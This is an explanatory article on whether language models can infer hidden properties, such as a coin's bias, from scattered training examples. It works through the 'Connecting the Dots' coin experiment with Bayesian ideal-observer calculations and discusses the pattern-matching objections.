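# How language models infer hidden properties from scattered evidence, and what this requires beyond pattern matching

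## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text and then produces new text one piece at a time. Most of the facts about the world that it can produce appeared in that text in some wording. But a careful human reader can also work out facts that no single text states, by combining evidence from many texts. Researchers are studying whether language models can do this too, and the simplest experiment uses a coin.

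In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that were current at the time, on a few thousand short texts, each reporting one flip of a coin named KLS. One text is a piece of Python code that flips the coin and prints "H". Another compares the flip with a bet and prints "success". Another prints "Yes" or "No" according to whether the coin landed tails. No text says how often KLS lands heads. The researchers then asked the models whether KLS is a fair coin, with none of the training texts in the prompt, and the models had partial success. How much a correct answer proves depends on how else the model could have reached it.

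### Probabilities, weights and prompts

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in the network that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token.

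For a coin this has a neat consequence. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability *p* and the model gives heads the probability *q*. The average error is then

*L*(*q*) = −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

and setting its derivative to zero gives *q* = *p*. The best possible predictor of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time gives "H" a probability of exactly 0.8. So training on single flips pushes the model's predictions towards the coin's bias, at least in principle, although nobody ever names the bias.

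That is still far from knowing the coin is biased. Treutlein and colleagues used four coins and fifteen ways of wording a flip, which makes sixty different prompts. A model could store a frequency for each prompt and reach the lowest possible error without holding any number for "the bias of KLS" that it could use elsewhere. A model that stored one number per coin would predict the training texts exactly as well, so only a different kind of question can distinguish the two.

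Developers train a model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns about Python, betting and fair coins from an enormous, general collection of text. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and the coin flips appear at this stage. A model can also get evidence from the prompt, the text it processes when it answers, which researchers call in-context evidence. In the coin experiment, the prompt contains the question but no flips, so any information the model has about KLS must be stored in its weights.

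Models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, explain that this makes a large difference because one pass through the network, a forward pass, has a fixed depth and so can't run a search whose length depends on the problem. Each written step becomes part of the text, and the next pass can build on it. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, describe the process as breaking one hard prediction into a sequence of easier ones. Most of the coin questions prevent this by allowing only a letter or number as the reply, so the model can't write down the flips it remembers and count them.

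### The formal set-up

The coin's probability of heads is a latent variable: it shapes every observation and appears in none of them. Treutlein and colleagues build their definition on this. They start from a latent state *z*, one of a set *Z* of possible states, and two functions that generate text from it:

*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ ∈ *D* ~ φ_T(*z*) (training documents)

*Q* ~ φ_E(*z*) (evaluation questions)

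The model trains on the documents in *D* and then answers the questions in *Q*, with nothing from *D* in its prompt. The questions differ in form from the documents and require skills from pretraining, and a model can do well on them only if it has learned *z*. This tests inductive out-of-context reasoning, which is the ability to infer *z* from many indirect observations in training and apply it to something else.

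For the coin, *z* might be a heads probability of 0.8. The function φ_T flips the coin and writes down the result in one of the wordings. The function φ_E might produce a question about which of the four coins to use to get heads, or whether to stake 25 or 75 on heads. A reflection question asks for the value of *z* directly. In another experiment, *z* is the identity of a place called only "City 50337" in the texts. The training documents give its distances and directions from known cities, and the evaluation asks what country it is in or what people there eat.

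The condition that only a model that has learned *z* can do well has to be checked, because a model may give the right answer for other reasons. Asked to name an unknown city, it may say Paris because Paris is famous. For most questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore measure a baseline, which is how often the model gives the same answer when asked about something else. In an experiment with nineteen hidden arithmetic functions, they check how much probability the model gives the definition "x + 14" when the question concerns one of the other functions. A model that chose among the nineteen definitions at random would score 1/19 whether or not "x + 14" was correct, so only a score above the baseline counts as evidence that the model has learned *z*.

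The definition is also purely behavioural. It specifies the inputs and the required outputs, but not how the model gets from one to the other.

### Induction, deduction and abduction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats deduction, induction and abduction as the three major types of inference. Charles Peirce, who coined the term abduction, illustrated the differences with a bag of beans, an example that nLab's *abductive reasoning* reproduces. Induction goes from cases to a rule: these beans are from that bag and are white, so all the beans in the bag are white. Deduction applies the rule to a case: all the beans in the bag are white and these are from it, so these are white. Abduction goes from an observation to a possible explanation: these beans are white and all the beans in that bag are white, so these probably came from the bag.

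Inferring a coin's bias from its flips is induction. The deductive counterpart is answering, without writing out any steps, a question that requires combining two facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) finetuned models including GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was familiar from pretraining. The question about food in City 50337 is of this easier kind because it combines a newly learned fact with an old one. Later models do better on facts they already know. In a Redwood Research blog post, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact ones.

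Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested the abductive case. They finetuned GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, including "Pangolin", which always answers in German, but not on any examples of the chatbots' replies. They then put German replies in the prompt as if the model had written them and asked the model its name. It could infer "Pangolin" but struggled with the other two chatbots. Unlike in the coin experiment, where no text contains the explanation, the training text here stated it explicitly, and the model had to match it to new observations.

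The borders between these kinds of inference are not sharp. A model that infers that a city is Paris because that would explain a list of distances is doing something Peirce might well have called abduction, even though Treutlein and colleagues call it inductive. They use the word to mean that the evidence is scattered over many training texts.

### Evans's definition and its admissions

Owain Evans, who managed the *Connecting the Dots* project, defines out-of-context reasoning more broadly in a short primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026). By his definition, it occurs when a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, and that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model is currently processing. The reasoning may take place in the forward pass or during training, and it may be logical, as with the two-fact questions, or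 probabilistic, as with the coin. Evans notes that other definitions exist in the literature.

He admits that "often we do not know for sure" whether a model reasoned or simply memorised the answer. The practical remedy is to choose questions whose answers are very unlikely to appear ready-made in the training text. He gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Probably no web page contains that question with its answer, Camilo José Cela, but one can't be sure without searching the training data.

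He also admits that, for induction in particular, some of the reasoning could be said to happen during training, as the model "learns a way to compress the data". With the sixty coin prompts, the model could store one number for each of the four coins instead of sixty frequencies. If training has already done that, the model only reads out a finished result when it is later asked about KLS, and it would be misleading to picture it weighing up flips at that point. Some people would not call this reasoning, but learning the four numbers would still be a real achievement, and it would be worth finding out whether the model has them.

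### What "only pattern matching" can mean

The standing objection to all such results is that the model is only matching patterns. For example, *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) argues that what looks like reasoning may be the model retrieving trained responses based on surface features, and points out that small changes in a prompt's format can drastically affect accuracy even when the meaning stays the same.

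That objection depends heavily on the word "only". *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people also rely on pattern matching for everyday causal problems, because it suits those problems better than an abstract model would. Nadgir and colleagues treat pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning as two ends of a spectrum. A model is closer to the step-by-step end when each next token depends on a small stretch of recent text, and closer to the recognition end when it depends on a long one. By that measure, a one-letter answer about a coin, with no working shown, is near the recognition end by design. The label "pattern matching" therefore settles very little, and it is more useful to ask which mechanism the objector means. There are at least three candidates, and different observations count against each.

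A model may reach a right answer by recalling stored text. Nwadike and colleagues define memorisation as reproducing a token sequence almost exactly, in a way that survives only small changes of wording. A looser form is the shortcut, where a model links two names because they often occur together. A right answer that no training text contains is evidence against recall. Balesni, Korbak and Evans invent their facts so that no training text contains the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use real facts and exclude every question whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

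The coin experiment meets this standard fairly easily. The coins' names are arbitrary, their biases change from one training run to the next, and no row mentions fairness. Recall could explain the result only if the model retrieved stored rows when questioned and tallied them then. Treutlein and colleagues think this is unlikely. GPT-3.5 did worse on their tasks with up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt than it did after finetuning, so it would have to tally remembered flips better than flips it was shown.

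Interpolation between similar examples is harder to exclude, partly because people seldom say what they mean by it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, do say. Imagine a task with three input tokens and a hidden intermediate step,

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃).

The learner receives only inputs and outputs. In this data, two different opening pairs may give the same output whenever the third token is the same. If this holds in at least *k* shared contexts, with no exceptions, the pairs are functionally *k*-equivalent, and a pattern matcher can swap one for the other. The coverage of the training data is the set of all inputs that such swaps can reach from a training example. A learner that only makes these swaps has no basis for answering inputs outside the coverage.

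Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on random tasks of this sort, with fifty possible tokens. On new combinations inside the coverage, accuracy rose with the number of shared contexts. On combinations outside it, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in fifty, no matter how long the models trained. Success outside the coverage would therefore count against interpolation and require some other mechanism, such as using a general property of the function.

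The question "Is KLS a fair coin?" seems to fall outside the coverage of the coin texts, since swapping fragments cannot turn a printed "H" into a verdict on fairness. This judgement is informal because the definition applies to fixed-length sequences from a known dataset. GPT-4's pretraining also included a vast amount of text about coins, which Treutlein and colleagues could not access. For large models, a more practical sign is whether performance depends on how much similar material was in the training data. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that illegal moves become much more frequent as the amount of relevant prior material falls, although the rules of chess are the same in every position. A player who knew the rules would not show this pattern, or would show it less sharply.

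The remaining candidate is that the evidence triggers a concept the model already had. Reports of mostly heads might only lead the model to attach the ready-made concept "trick coin" to the name KLS. This is the hardest of the three to argue against, because the evidence would still have an effect, and because choosing the right concept from scattered evidence is itself a kind of inference. If triggering is the explanation, the model should do well where a familiar concept fits and badly where the truth is unfamiliar or lies between two familiar values. The concept "trick coin" doesn't distinguish a heads probability of 0.7 from one of 0.8, and hardly anyone has a ready-made concept of the function that adds 883, so success on questions like these counts against triggering.

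When a model wrongly chooses a more famous answer over the one its evidence supports, that is evidence of pattern matching. Treutlein and colleagues found a clear case while choosing cities for their experiment. When the hidden city was Ankara, finetuned GPT-3.5 models mistook it for Istanbul, even when the training texts included distances to nearby Turkish cities, which are enough to place Ankara on a map.

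## What scattered coin flips can show: the ideal observer

Someone who has only two or three rough distances, and who knows that people write about Istanbul far more often than Ankara, could sensibly guess Istanbul even when the answer is Ankara. After many accurate distances, the same guess would be a mistake. Telling these situations apart requires knowing how much the evidence can support. For coin flips, probability theory gives an exact answer, and a calculation that reaches it is called an ideal observer. A model that does worse than the ideal observer has not made full use of the evidence, and one that seems to do consistently better must have got its answer from somewhere other than the flips.

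### Two candidate biases

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.8 or 0.7, and *D* is a record of independent flips. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two candidates after the flips:

P(0.8 | *D*) / P(0.7 | *D*) = [P(0.8) / P(0.7)] × [P(*D* | 0.8) / P(*D* | 0.7)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which come from whatever the observer knew beforehand. The second is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable this record is if the bias is 0.8 than if it is 0.7. Since the flips are independent, each one multiplies the ratio by its own factor, and taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A head adds ln(0.8/0.7), about 0.13. A tail adds ln(0.2/0.3), which is about −0.41. After *h* heads and *t* tails,

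log-likelihood ratio ≈ 0.134*h* − 0.405*t*.

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A tail counts three times as much as a head because the 0.7 coin lands tails 1.5 times as often as the 0.8 coin, while the 0.8 coin lands heads only about 1.14 times as often as the 0.7 coin.

If the coin is the 0.8 one, a flip yields on average 0.8 × 0.134 − 0.2 × 0.405, or about 0.026 nats of evidence for the true bias. When the alternative is a fair coin, a head adds 0.47 nats and a tail subtracts 0.92, so the average is about 0.19 nats, more than seven times as much.

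If a coin lands heads in 16 of 20 flips, the evidence favours a 0.8 chance of heads over 0.7 by only 1.7 to 1, even though exactly 80% of the flips were heads. It favours 0.8 over 0.5 by about 47 to 1, but an ideal observer must also take the prior odds into account. An observer who initially thought that fair coins outnumber coins with a 0.8 chance of heads by 99 to 1 should still favour the fair coin by about 2 to 1. More flips with the same share of heads would change this observer's mind, because the likelihood ratio would keep growing while the prior odds stayed the same.

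### How many flips are enough

In an appendix to *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues calculate how many flips are needed to tell a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads from one with a 0.8 chance. They treat the two biases as equally likely beforehand and consider an observer who flips the coin *n* times and answers "0.8" if the number of heads reaches some threshold. For each *n*, they choose the threshold with the lowest average error rate, then find the smallest *n* at which that rate falls below a chosen level. The observer needs 122 flips for 90% accuracy and 200 for 95%. No other way of deciding does better on average, so no observer, human or machine, can reach these accuracies with fewer flips.

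A rough calculation shows where the numbers come from. In *n* flips of a coin with bias *p*, the proportion of heads scatters around *p* with a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, where σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For an error rate of 10%, the threshold has to lie about 1.28 standard deviations from each of the two biases. The gap between the biases *p* and *q* must therefore be at least 1.28(σ*ₚ* + σ*_q*)/√*n*, which gives

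*n* ≈ [1.28(σ*ₚ* + σ*_q*) / (*q* − *p*)]².

For 0.7 and 0.8, this gives 121, one less than the exact figure. The table also gives results for comparisons with a fair coin, where the exact figures again follow the method in the appendix.

| Biases to tell apart | Average evidence per flip of the more biased coin | Flips for 90% accuracy, approximate | Flips for 90% accuracy, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
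| 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.026 nats | 121 | 122 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.082 nats | 38 | 39 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.19 nats | 15 | 16 |

The gap is squared in the formula, so the number of flips needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. Telling 0.75 from 0.8 takes about 456 flips. In each row of the table, the exact number of flips multiplied by the average yield comes to a little over three nats, or odds of more than 20 to 1. This is well above the 9 to 1 odds that correspond to a probability of 90%, because the total varies by chance from record to record. Its average has to be well above zero for nine records in ten to end up on the right side of zero.

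An observer who is right 90% of the time overall should be more or less confident depending on how many heads come up. With 122 flips, the best rule is to answer 0.8 at 92 heads or more. At exactly 92, the odds for 0.8 over 0.7 are only 1.13 to 1. At 98 heads, about what a 0.8 coin usually gives, they are 29 to 1. An ideal observer would report its confidence along with its answer, since the answer is 0.8 in both cases.

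The minimum of 122 assumes that chance decided each flip, but in the coin experiment the researchers fixed the proportions in the training rows. For a coin with a bias of 0.8, one answer to each prompt appears exactly four times as often as the other. A complete set of rows is therefore slightly more regular than real flips would be, and an observer using the likelihood ratio would pick the right bias from any complete set, even a small one. The figure still rules out reliable success by a learner that retains only a small random sample of the rows. Ten or twenty remembered flips are enough to suspect a bias but far too few to tell reliably whether it is 0.7 or 0.8.

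### Counts, and the translation that comes first

The log-likelihood ratio above depends on the flips only through *h* and *t*, because any particular sequence of flips has probability *p^h*(1 − *p*)*^t*, whatever the order of heads and tails. An observer can therefore reduce fifteen hundred reports on a coin to these two counts without losing any information about its bias, which is why statisticians call the counts sufficient. Two observers who read the same reports in different orders should reach the same conclusion.

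This holds only if the flips are independent and the bias stays the same. If someone swapped the coin halfway through, ten heads followed by ten tails would mean something different from an alternating sequence, and the counts would no longer be enough.

A learner also has to work out the counts from reports that record the flips in different ways. A row that prints "H" is a head. "Fail", from a program that bets on heads, is a tail. "Yes" is also a tail when the program asks whether the coin landed tails. A reader has to understand the code to count these three reports as one head and two tails. The calculation starts from the counts, so it leaves out this translation, which is probably a good part of the work for a language model.

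Misreading the reports can cancel the evidence of a coin's bias. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8, and of 100 reports on its flips, half give the side and half answer the question "Was it tails?" The first half contains 40 "H" and 10 "T", and the second half 10 "Yes" and 40 "No". A reader who took every "Yes" for a head would count 50 heads in 100 flips and conclude that the coin was fair.

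Occasional mistakes do less harm, but still a lot. If a reader misreads one report in ten at random, a 0.8 coin appears to land heads 74% of the time and a 0.7 coin 66%. By the formula above, telling them apart then takes about 214 flips instead of 121, even if the reader knows the error rate and allows for it. So when a model falls short of the ideal observer, it may be misreading single reports, combining them badly, or both, and we can't tell which from the final answer alone.

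### Fair or biased?

Whether KLS is a fair coin is a less well-defined question than whether its bias is 0.7 or 0.8, though it looks simpler, because "biased" covers every probability other than exactly 0.5. To compute how probable the flips are if the coin is biased, an observer has to decide how probable each strength of bias was before seeing any flips, and then use those weights to average the probability of the flips over all of them.

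One simple choice is a uniform prior, which treats every probability of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average of *p^h*(1 − *p*)*^t* over that range is *h*! *t*!/(*n* + 1)!, where *n* = *h* + *t*. A fair coin gives any particular sequence the probability 1/2*ⁿ*. Dividing one by the other gives the Bayes factor, which is the likelihood ratio for hypotheses that may contain a whole spread of values:

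Bayes factor for "biased" = 2*ⁿ h*! *t*! / (*n* + 1)!

Sixteen heads in 20 flips favour a biased coin over a fair one by about 10 to 1. Eight heads in 10 flips, the same proportion, favour a biased coin by about 2 to 1. Ten heads in 20 flips favour a fair coin by almost 4 to 1.

The same 16 heads in 20 favoured a bias of exactly 0.8 over fairness by 47 to 1. The figure falls to 10 because the uniform prior also includes biases such as 0.1 and 0.3, which make this record very improbable and lower its average probability. A hypothesis that allows for many possible outcomes can't make any one of them very probable. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, connects this kind of Bayesian comparison with the old advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the observations. The averaging produces this preference without a separate assumption in favour of simplicity.

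A real coin discussed in Allen Downey's textbook *Think Bayes* shows how much the choice of prior matters. In 2002 *The Guardian* reported that a Belgian one-euro coin, spun on its edge 250 times, had come up heads 140 times. A statistics lecturer told the newspaper that this looked very suspicious, since a fair coin would give a result that extreme less than 7% of the time. Downey compares fairness with several definitions of "biased". If "biased" means that the probability of heads is exactly 140/250, the spins favour it by 6.1 to 1, but this is cheating, because the definition takes its value from the data. If it means that the probability is either 0.4 or 0.6, with both equally likely, the ratio drops to 1.3. It is 0.84 with a prior that slopes down on both sides from 0.5, and 0.47 with a uniform prior, so under these two definitions the spins slightly favour a fair coin. Downey concludes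 that reasonable people could disagree about the right definition, but that the evidence is fairly weak under any of them.

A language model asked whether KLS is fair is in much the same position. It hasn't been told what strengths of bias to expect, so it has to rely on some expectation from pretraining. With 20 flips, two models with different expectations could give opposite answers and both be reasoning correctly. With 100 flips and 80 heads, the uniform prior gives odds of more than 20 million to 1 for "biased", and no sensible prior would make "fair" the more likely answer. The same 100 flips favour 0.8 over 0.7 by only 13 to 1. A model that had absorbed its evidence imperfectly could thus do well on the question about fairness and still be unsure about the exact bias.

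### An estimate and the weight behind it

Often the observer has to estimate the bias without a fixed list of candidates. It then needs a probability distribution over all possible values of *p*, and the natural choice for coin flips is a Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a density proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1), and the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). The probability of a sequence with *h* heads and *t* tails is *p^h*(1 − *p*)*^t*. Multiplying the prior density by this probability adds *h* to the first exponent and *t* to the second, so the posterior is Beta(*a* + *h*, *b* + *t*).

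The posterior mean, (*a* + *h*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*), is also the probability the observer should give to heads on the next flip. Starting from a uniform prior, 8 heads in 10 flips give a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. With 80 heads in 100 flips, the mean is 0.79 and the standard deviation 0.04. With 1,200 in 1,500, the mean is almost exactly 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.01. The mean hardly moves after the first hundred flips, but the uncertainty around it keeps shrinking.

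The economist John Maynard Keynes used "the weight of an argument" to mean the amount of relevant evidence behind a conclusion, whichever way that evidence points. Peden (2018) prefers this phrase to the more common "weight of evidence", which people also use for how strongly the evidence confirms a hypothesis, and lawyers use for the balance of evidence about guilt. In a Beta distribution, the weight in Keynes's sense is the sum of the two parameters, which rises by one with every flip, whether heads or tails.

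Two observers can have the same mean but very different weights. Starting from uniform priors, one sees two heads and arrives at Beta(3, 1), while the other sees 74 heads and 24 tails and arrives at Beta(75, 25). Both give heads a probability of 0.75 on the next flip. If each then sees four tails, the first observer's estimate falls to 0.375 and the second's only to 0.72. Even before those tails, they would give different probabilities for two heads in a row, 0.60 for the first and 0.56 for the second, because the first observer still takes seriously the possibility that the coin nearly always lands heads.

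This matters for judging language models, because a model could store a good estimate of a coin's bias without recording how much evidence supports it. Each text in the coin experiment reports a single flip, and predicting a single flip requires only the mean.

### What the training loss rewards

How steeply the cross-entropy rises when a prediction *q* departs from the coin's bias *p* becomes clear when one splits it into two parts:

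*L*(*q*) = *L*(*p*) + [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

The first part, *L*(*p*), is the error that no predictor can remove, because the coin is random. For a bias of 0.8 it is about 0.50 nats per flip. The part in brackets is the extra error from predicting *q* when the truth is *p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. For *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7 it is 0.026 nats, the same as the average evidence per flip at the start of the calculation. For *q* = 0.5 it is 0.19. The reward in training for getting the bias right therefore equals the average evidence per flip that an ideal observer uses to identify it, so the reward is small when the evidence is weak. A model that predicts 0.7 for a 0.8 coin has an error only about 5% above the unavoidable level.

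With many coins and phrasings, the training loss is a sum of such terms:

total loss = Σ *L_ij*(*q_ij*),

where *q_ij* is the model's prediction for coin *i* in phrasing *j*. Each term contains only its own prediction, which is why sixty separate frequencies reach the minimum just as well as four shared biases do. The network's predictions do all depend on the same weights, which may make sharing easier to learn, but that is a fact about networks and training methods, and the minimum itself doesn't depend on it.

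An ideal observer, by contrast, would infer that the fifteen phrasings share one bias. Suppose it starts with equal probability on a shared bias and on separate biases, with uniform priors on the biases themselves, and then sees 80 heads and 20 tails in every phrasing. Fifteen identical results would be very unlikely if the biases were separate, and the Bayes factor, computed as before, favors one shared bias by more than 10¹³ to 1. The ideal-observer standard therefore requires more than training does, because a model can fit the rows perfectly without using the overwhelming evidence in them that the phrasings describe one coin.

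The difference appears when a question combines a coin and a phrasing that were never paired in training. Suppose a researcher trained a model on KLS in fourteen of the phrasings, used the fifteenth only for other coins, and then asked about KLS in the fifteenth. A table of separate frequencies would have no entry for that combination, and any prediction from 0 to 1 would fit the training rows equally well. A model that had one number for KLS, and had learned from the other coins how to read the phrasing, could give the right probability immediately.

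## The coin experiment: training on single flips, then asking about the coin

The coin experiment in *Connecting the Dots* used every coin in all fifteen phrasings during training, so no pairing of coin and phrasing was left for testing. Any evidence that a model had learned more about a coin than the sixty prompts required had to come from questions that look nothing like the training texts.

### Four coins and 120 rows

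The coins are named KLS, MPQ, PKR and SQM. In each training run, two are fair, one is biased towards heads and one is equally biased towards tails. The favoured side has a probability of 0.8 in half of the runs and 0.7 in the other half. Treutlein and colleagues varied which names had which biases between runs, in case the models had learned associations with the letters in pretraining. They finetuned 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and 8 of GPT-4 through OpenAI's finetuning service, where customers submit training rows and choose a few settings but cannot see the training procedure.

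Each row consists of a short Python program and its output. The program imports a coin from an invented package called `casino_backend.coins`, flips it once and prints something that depends on the result. Training adjusts only the model's prediction of the output, not of the program. One of the programs takes a bet on heads, and its central line is

`return "success" if KLS.flip() == bet else "fail"`

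Another checks for tails:

`return "Yes" if KLS.flip() == "T" else "No"`

Suppose KLS lands heads 80% of the time. Of the hundred rows with the betting program, 80 end in "success" and 20 in "fail". Of the hundred rows with the other program, 20 end in "Yes" and 80 in "No". A learner that only counted encouraging words would find 100 of them in the 200 rows. For a coin that lands tails 80% of the time, it would find 20 "success" and 80 "Yes", also 100 in total, so it couldn't use the count to tell the two coins apart.

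Counting letters near the coin's name also fails. The betting program always contains an "H" and the other always contains a "T", whichever side the coin lands on, and all four coins come with the same fifteen programs. The only evidence is which output follows which program, and a learner can't interpret it without working out what the program does.

The simplest phrasing is an exception because it prints the result of `KLS.flip()` directly, as "H" or "T". A learner could notice that "H" follows this program four times as often as "T" without understanding any of the more roundabout phrasings, and this matters a good deal for what the experiment can prove.

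Fifteen programs, four coins and two possible outputs give 120 distinct rows. The training set repeats them to reach 6,000 rows, or 1,500 for each coin and 100 for each prompt. The models trained on the whole set four times in batches of four rows, for a total of 6,000 weight updates. The extra passes add no evidence. An observer who mistook them for new flips would be too confident in its estimate of the coin's bias, but the estimate would still be 0.8, since 4,800 heads in 6,000 flips is the same proportion as 1,200 in 1,500.

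### Six questions about each coin

The researchers then asked six kinds of question, none of which had appeared in training. Five are multiple-choice, scored by the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The researchers asked about both heads and tails and, in most cases, also rotated the order of the options. Both precautions are sensible, because work by Van Koevering and Kleinberg, cited in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), found that models' predictions of coin flips leaned towards heads and towards whichever outcome the prompt mentioned first.

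Three of the questions require knowing only the direction of the coin's bias. The simplest is whether KLS is more or less likely to land "H". In the betting question, the model must stake either 25 or 75 on a named side, and it wins or loses the amount it stakes. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, a bet on heads gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the stake on average, so staking 75 gains 45 and staking 25 gains 15. If the coin lands tails 80% of the time, these become expected losses. The model should stake 75 in the first case and 25 in the second, so always staking 75 is right half the time.

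In the remaining question about direction, the model receives a side and has to choose which of the four coins to flip to get it. This reverses the training task, in which the model always received a coin and had to supply the result.

The researchers asked the models directly whether each coin was biased or fair, using two wordings. One uses the words "biased" and "fair", and the other asks whether the probabilities of H and T are equal or different. The score is the probability the model gives to "biased" when the coin is biased, and the baseline is the probability it gives to the same answer when the coin is fair. A model that calls every coin biased gets a high score and an equally high baseline.

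The last two are reflection questions, which ask for the strength of the bias. In one, someone has flipped KLS 100 times, and the model must say whether 70 or 80 heads is more likely. In the other, the model writes Python code for the coin, including a number called `heads` for the probability of landing heads. The researchers drew 100 of these code answers from each model and measured the share that fell within 0.1 of the true probability. The coin biased toward heads, the coin biased toward tails and the pair of fair coins each count for a third of the score. The baseline averages the same measure over all pairings of a coin with a target probability, whether or not they match. Treutlein and colleagues also tried asking for the probability directly, but the code version seemed to work slightly better.

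| Question | Baseline | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or less likely to land heads | 0.5 | above baseline | good |
| Bet 25 or 75 | 0.5 | above baseline | good |
| Which of four coins to flip | 0.25 | above baseline | good |
| Biased or fair | probability of calling a fair coin biased | failed | good |
| 70 or 80 heads in 100 flips | 0.5 | above baseline but low | above baseline but low |
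| Write the coin's code | average over all targets | above baseline but low | above baseline but low |

### What GPT-3.5 could not do

A simple explanation for GPT-3.5's results is that a model can answer the questions about direction just by linking the name KLS more strongly to "H" than to "T". This doesn't directly answer whether the coin is biased, because "biased" doesn't go with either side. For that, the model would have to compare the two links and infer a bias from a large difference between them. GPT-4 could apparently do something equivalent, but GPT-3.5 could not.

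The researchers found no meaningful difference between the two versions of the question, so the wording did not cause the failure. A prior belief that most coins are fair doesn't explain it either, because with 1,500 rows for each coin, the evidence for a bias of 0.7 or 0.8 would outweigh any sensible prior.

In the training task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also matched the coin programs' true probabilities about equally well. GPT-4 was better at using what it had learned to answer a new kind of question, and Treutlein and colleagues attribute part of this gap to its stronger general reasoning. They tuned the training settings only on GPT-3.5, so the settings are unlikely to have favoured GPT-4. But OpenAI may have built and finetuned the two models differently, and comparing only two models can't show that size made the difference.

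### Predictions more extreme than the coins

On the training prompts, the models gave the more common result of a biased coin too high a probability. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, they gave heads an average probability of about 0.97, and every model put it above 0.9. For a 70% coin, the average was about 0.82. Treutlein and colleagues had expected the models to give the 80% coin a probability of 0.8, the best possible prediction.

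This is a large error by the standard of the training loss. For the 0.8 coin the average cross-entropy is

*L*(0.97) = −0.8 ln 0.97 − 0.2 ln 0.03 ≈ 0.024 + 0.701 ≈ 0.73 nats.

A model that predicted 0.5 for each result would have an average error of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the correct prediction of 0.8 gives about 0.50. On these rows the finetuned models did worse than a model that had learned only that the output is one of two words. Nearly all of their error comes from the less common result, which appears in one row out of five and has an error of about 3.5 nats each time. Any prediction above about 0.964 for the more common result gives a larger average error than predicting 0.5.

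The comparison holds despite rounding, because even 0.965 gives an error of 0.70. It also holds despite the averaging over models and phrasings, because the error curve bends upwards, so predictions scattered around 0.97 have at least as high an average error as a uniform 0.97. The error was smaller for the 0.7 coin. Predicting 0.82 for it gives an error of 0.65 nats, which is more than the unavoidable 0.61 but still less than the error from calling the coin fair.

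The overshoot is strange because plain training on these rows should correct it. If the prediction is written as log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), the slope of the error curve is *q* − *p*. At the start, with *q* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.8, this slope pushes the prediction up with a strength of 0.30. When *q* reaches 0.97, the slope pushes it back down with a strength of 0.17, more than half as much.

Memorising the rows would not produce the overshoot either. Each prompt appears with both outputs, 80 times with one and 20 times with the other, so a model that remembered the rows perfectly would predict 0.8, as would a model that stored a single bias for each coin. Memorisation makes a model nearly certain in many other finetuning jobs because each prompt there has only one right answer. The overshoot therefore suggests that the models did not simply learn an accurate record of the frequencies.

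Treutlein and colleagues say that they don't know the cause and offer two conjectures. The first concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give replies that people prefer. This training is known to cause "mode collapse", in which a model's probabilities no longer reflect the frequencies in its training data, and the same mechanism may be responsible here. The second is that OpenAI's undisclosed finetuning procedure includes a step that helps with ordinary tasks and happens to have this effect on coins.

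Mode collapse would explain a tendency towards extreme answers before the coin training began. It doesn't explain why that tendency survived thousands of updates, each computed from rows in which the uncommon result kept turning up. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* reports that mode collapse also arises from supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given outputs, as it did with the coins. That makes the overshoot less surprising, but it adds another example more than it explains the cause.

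The sizes of the two overshoots also count against the idea that earlier training simply sharpened all of a model's probabilities. That would have multiplied the log-odds by the same factor for every coin, but going from 0.7 to 0.82 multiplies them by about 1.8, and going from 0.8 to 0.97 by about 2.5.

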